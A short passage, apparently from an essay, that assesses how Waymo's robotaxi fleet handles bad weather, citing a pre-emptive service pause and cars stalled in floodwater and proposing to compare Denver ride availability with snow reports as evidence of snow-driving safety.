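The second pause illustrates the fourth step of the procedure, because the operator expected a condition that its cars handled badly and kept them off the road. The stalled cars suggest a problem with the fifth step. At least some of them were still on the road when the water became more than they could handle, so either the cars or the people running the fleet recognised the limit too late.

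Outsiders can't see Waymo's miles by type of weather, its takeover rates or its rules for suspending service, but they can see when the app offers no rides. Comparing those hours in Denver with the airport's snow reports over a winter would show roughly how much snow the company trusts its cars to drive in. If the fleet ran through most of the storms without a rise in reported crashes, that would be much better evidence that its cars can drive safely in snow than another ten million miles in Phoenix.
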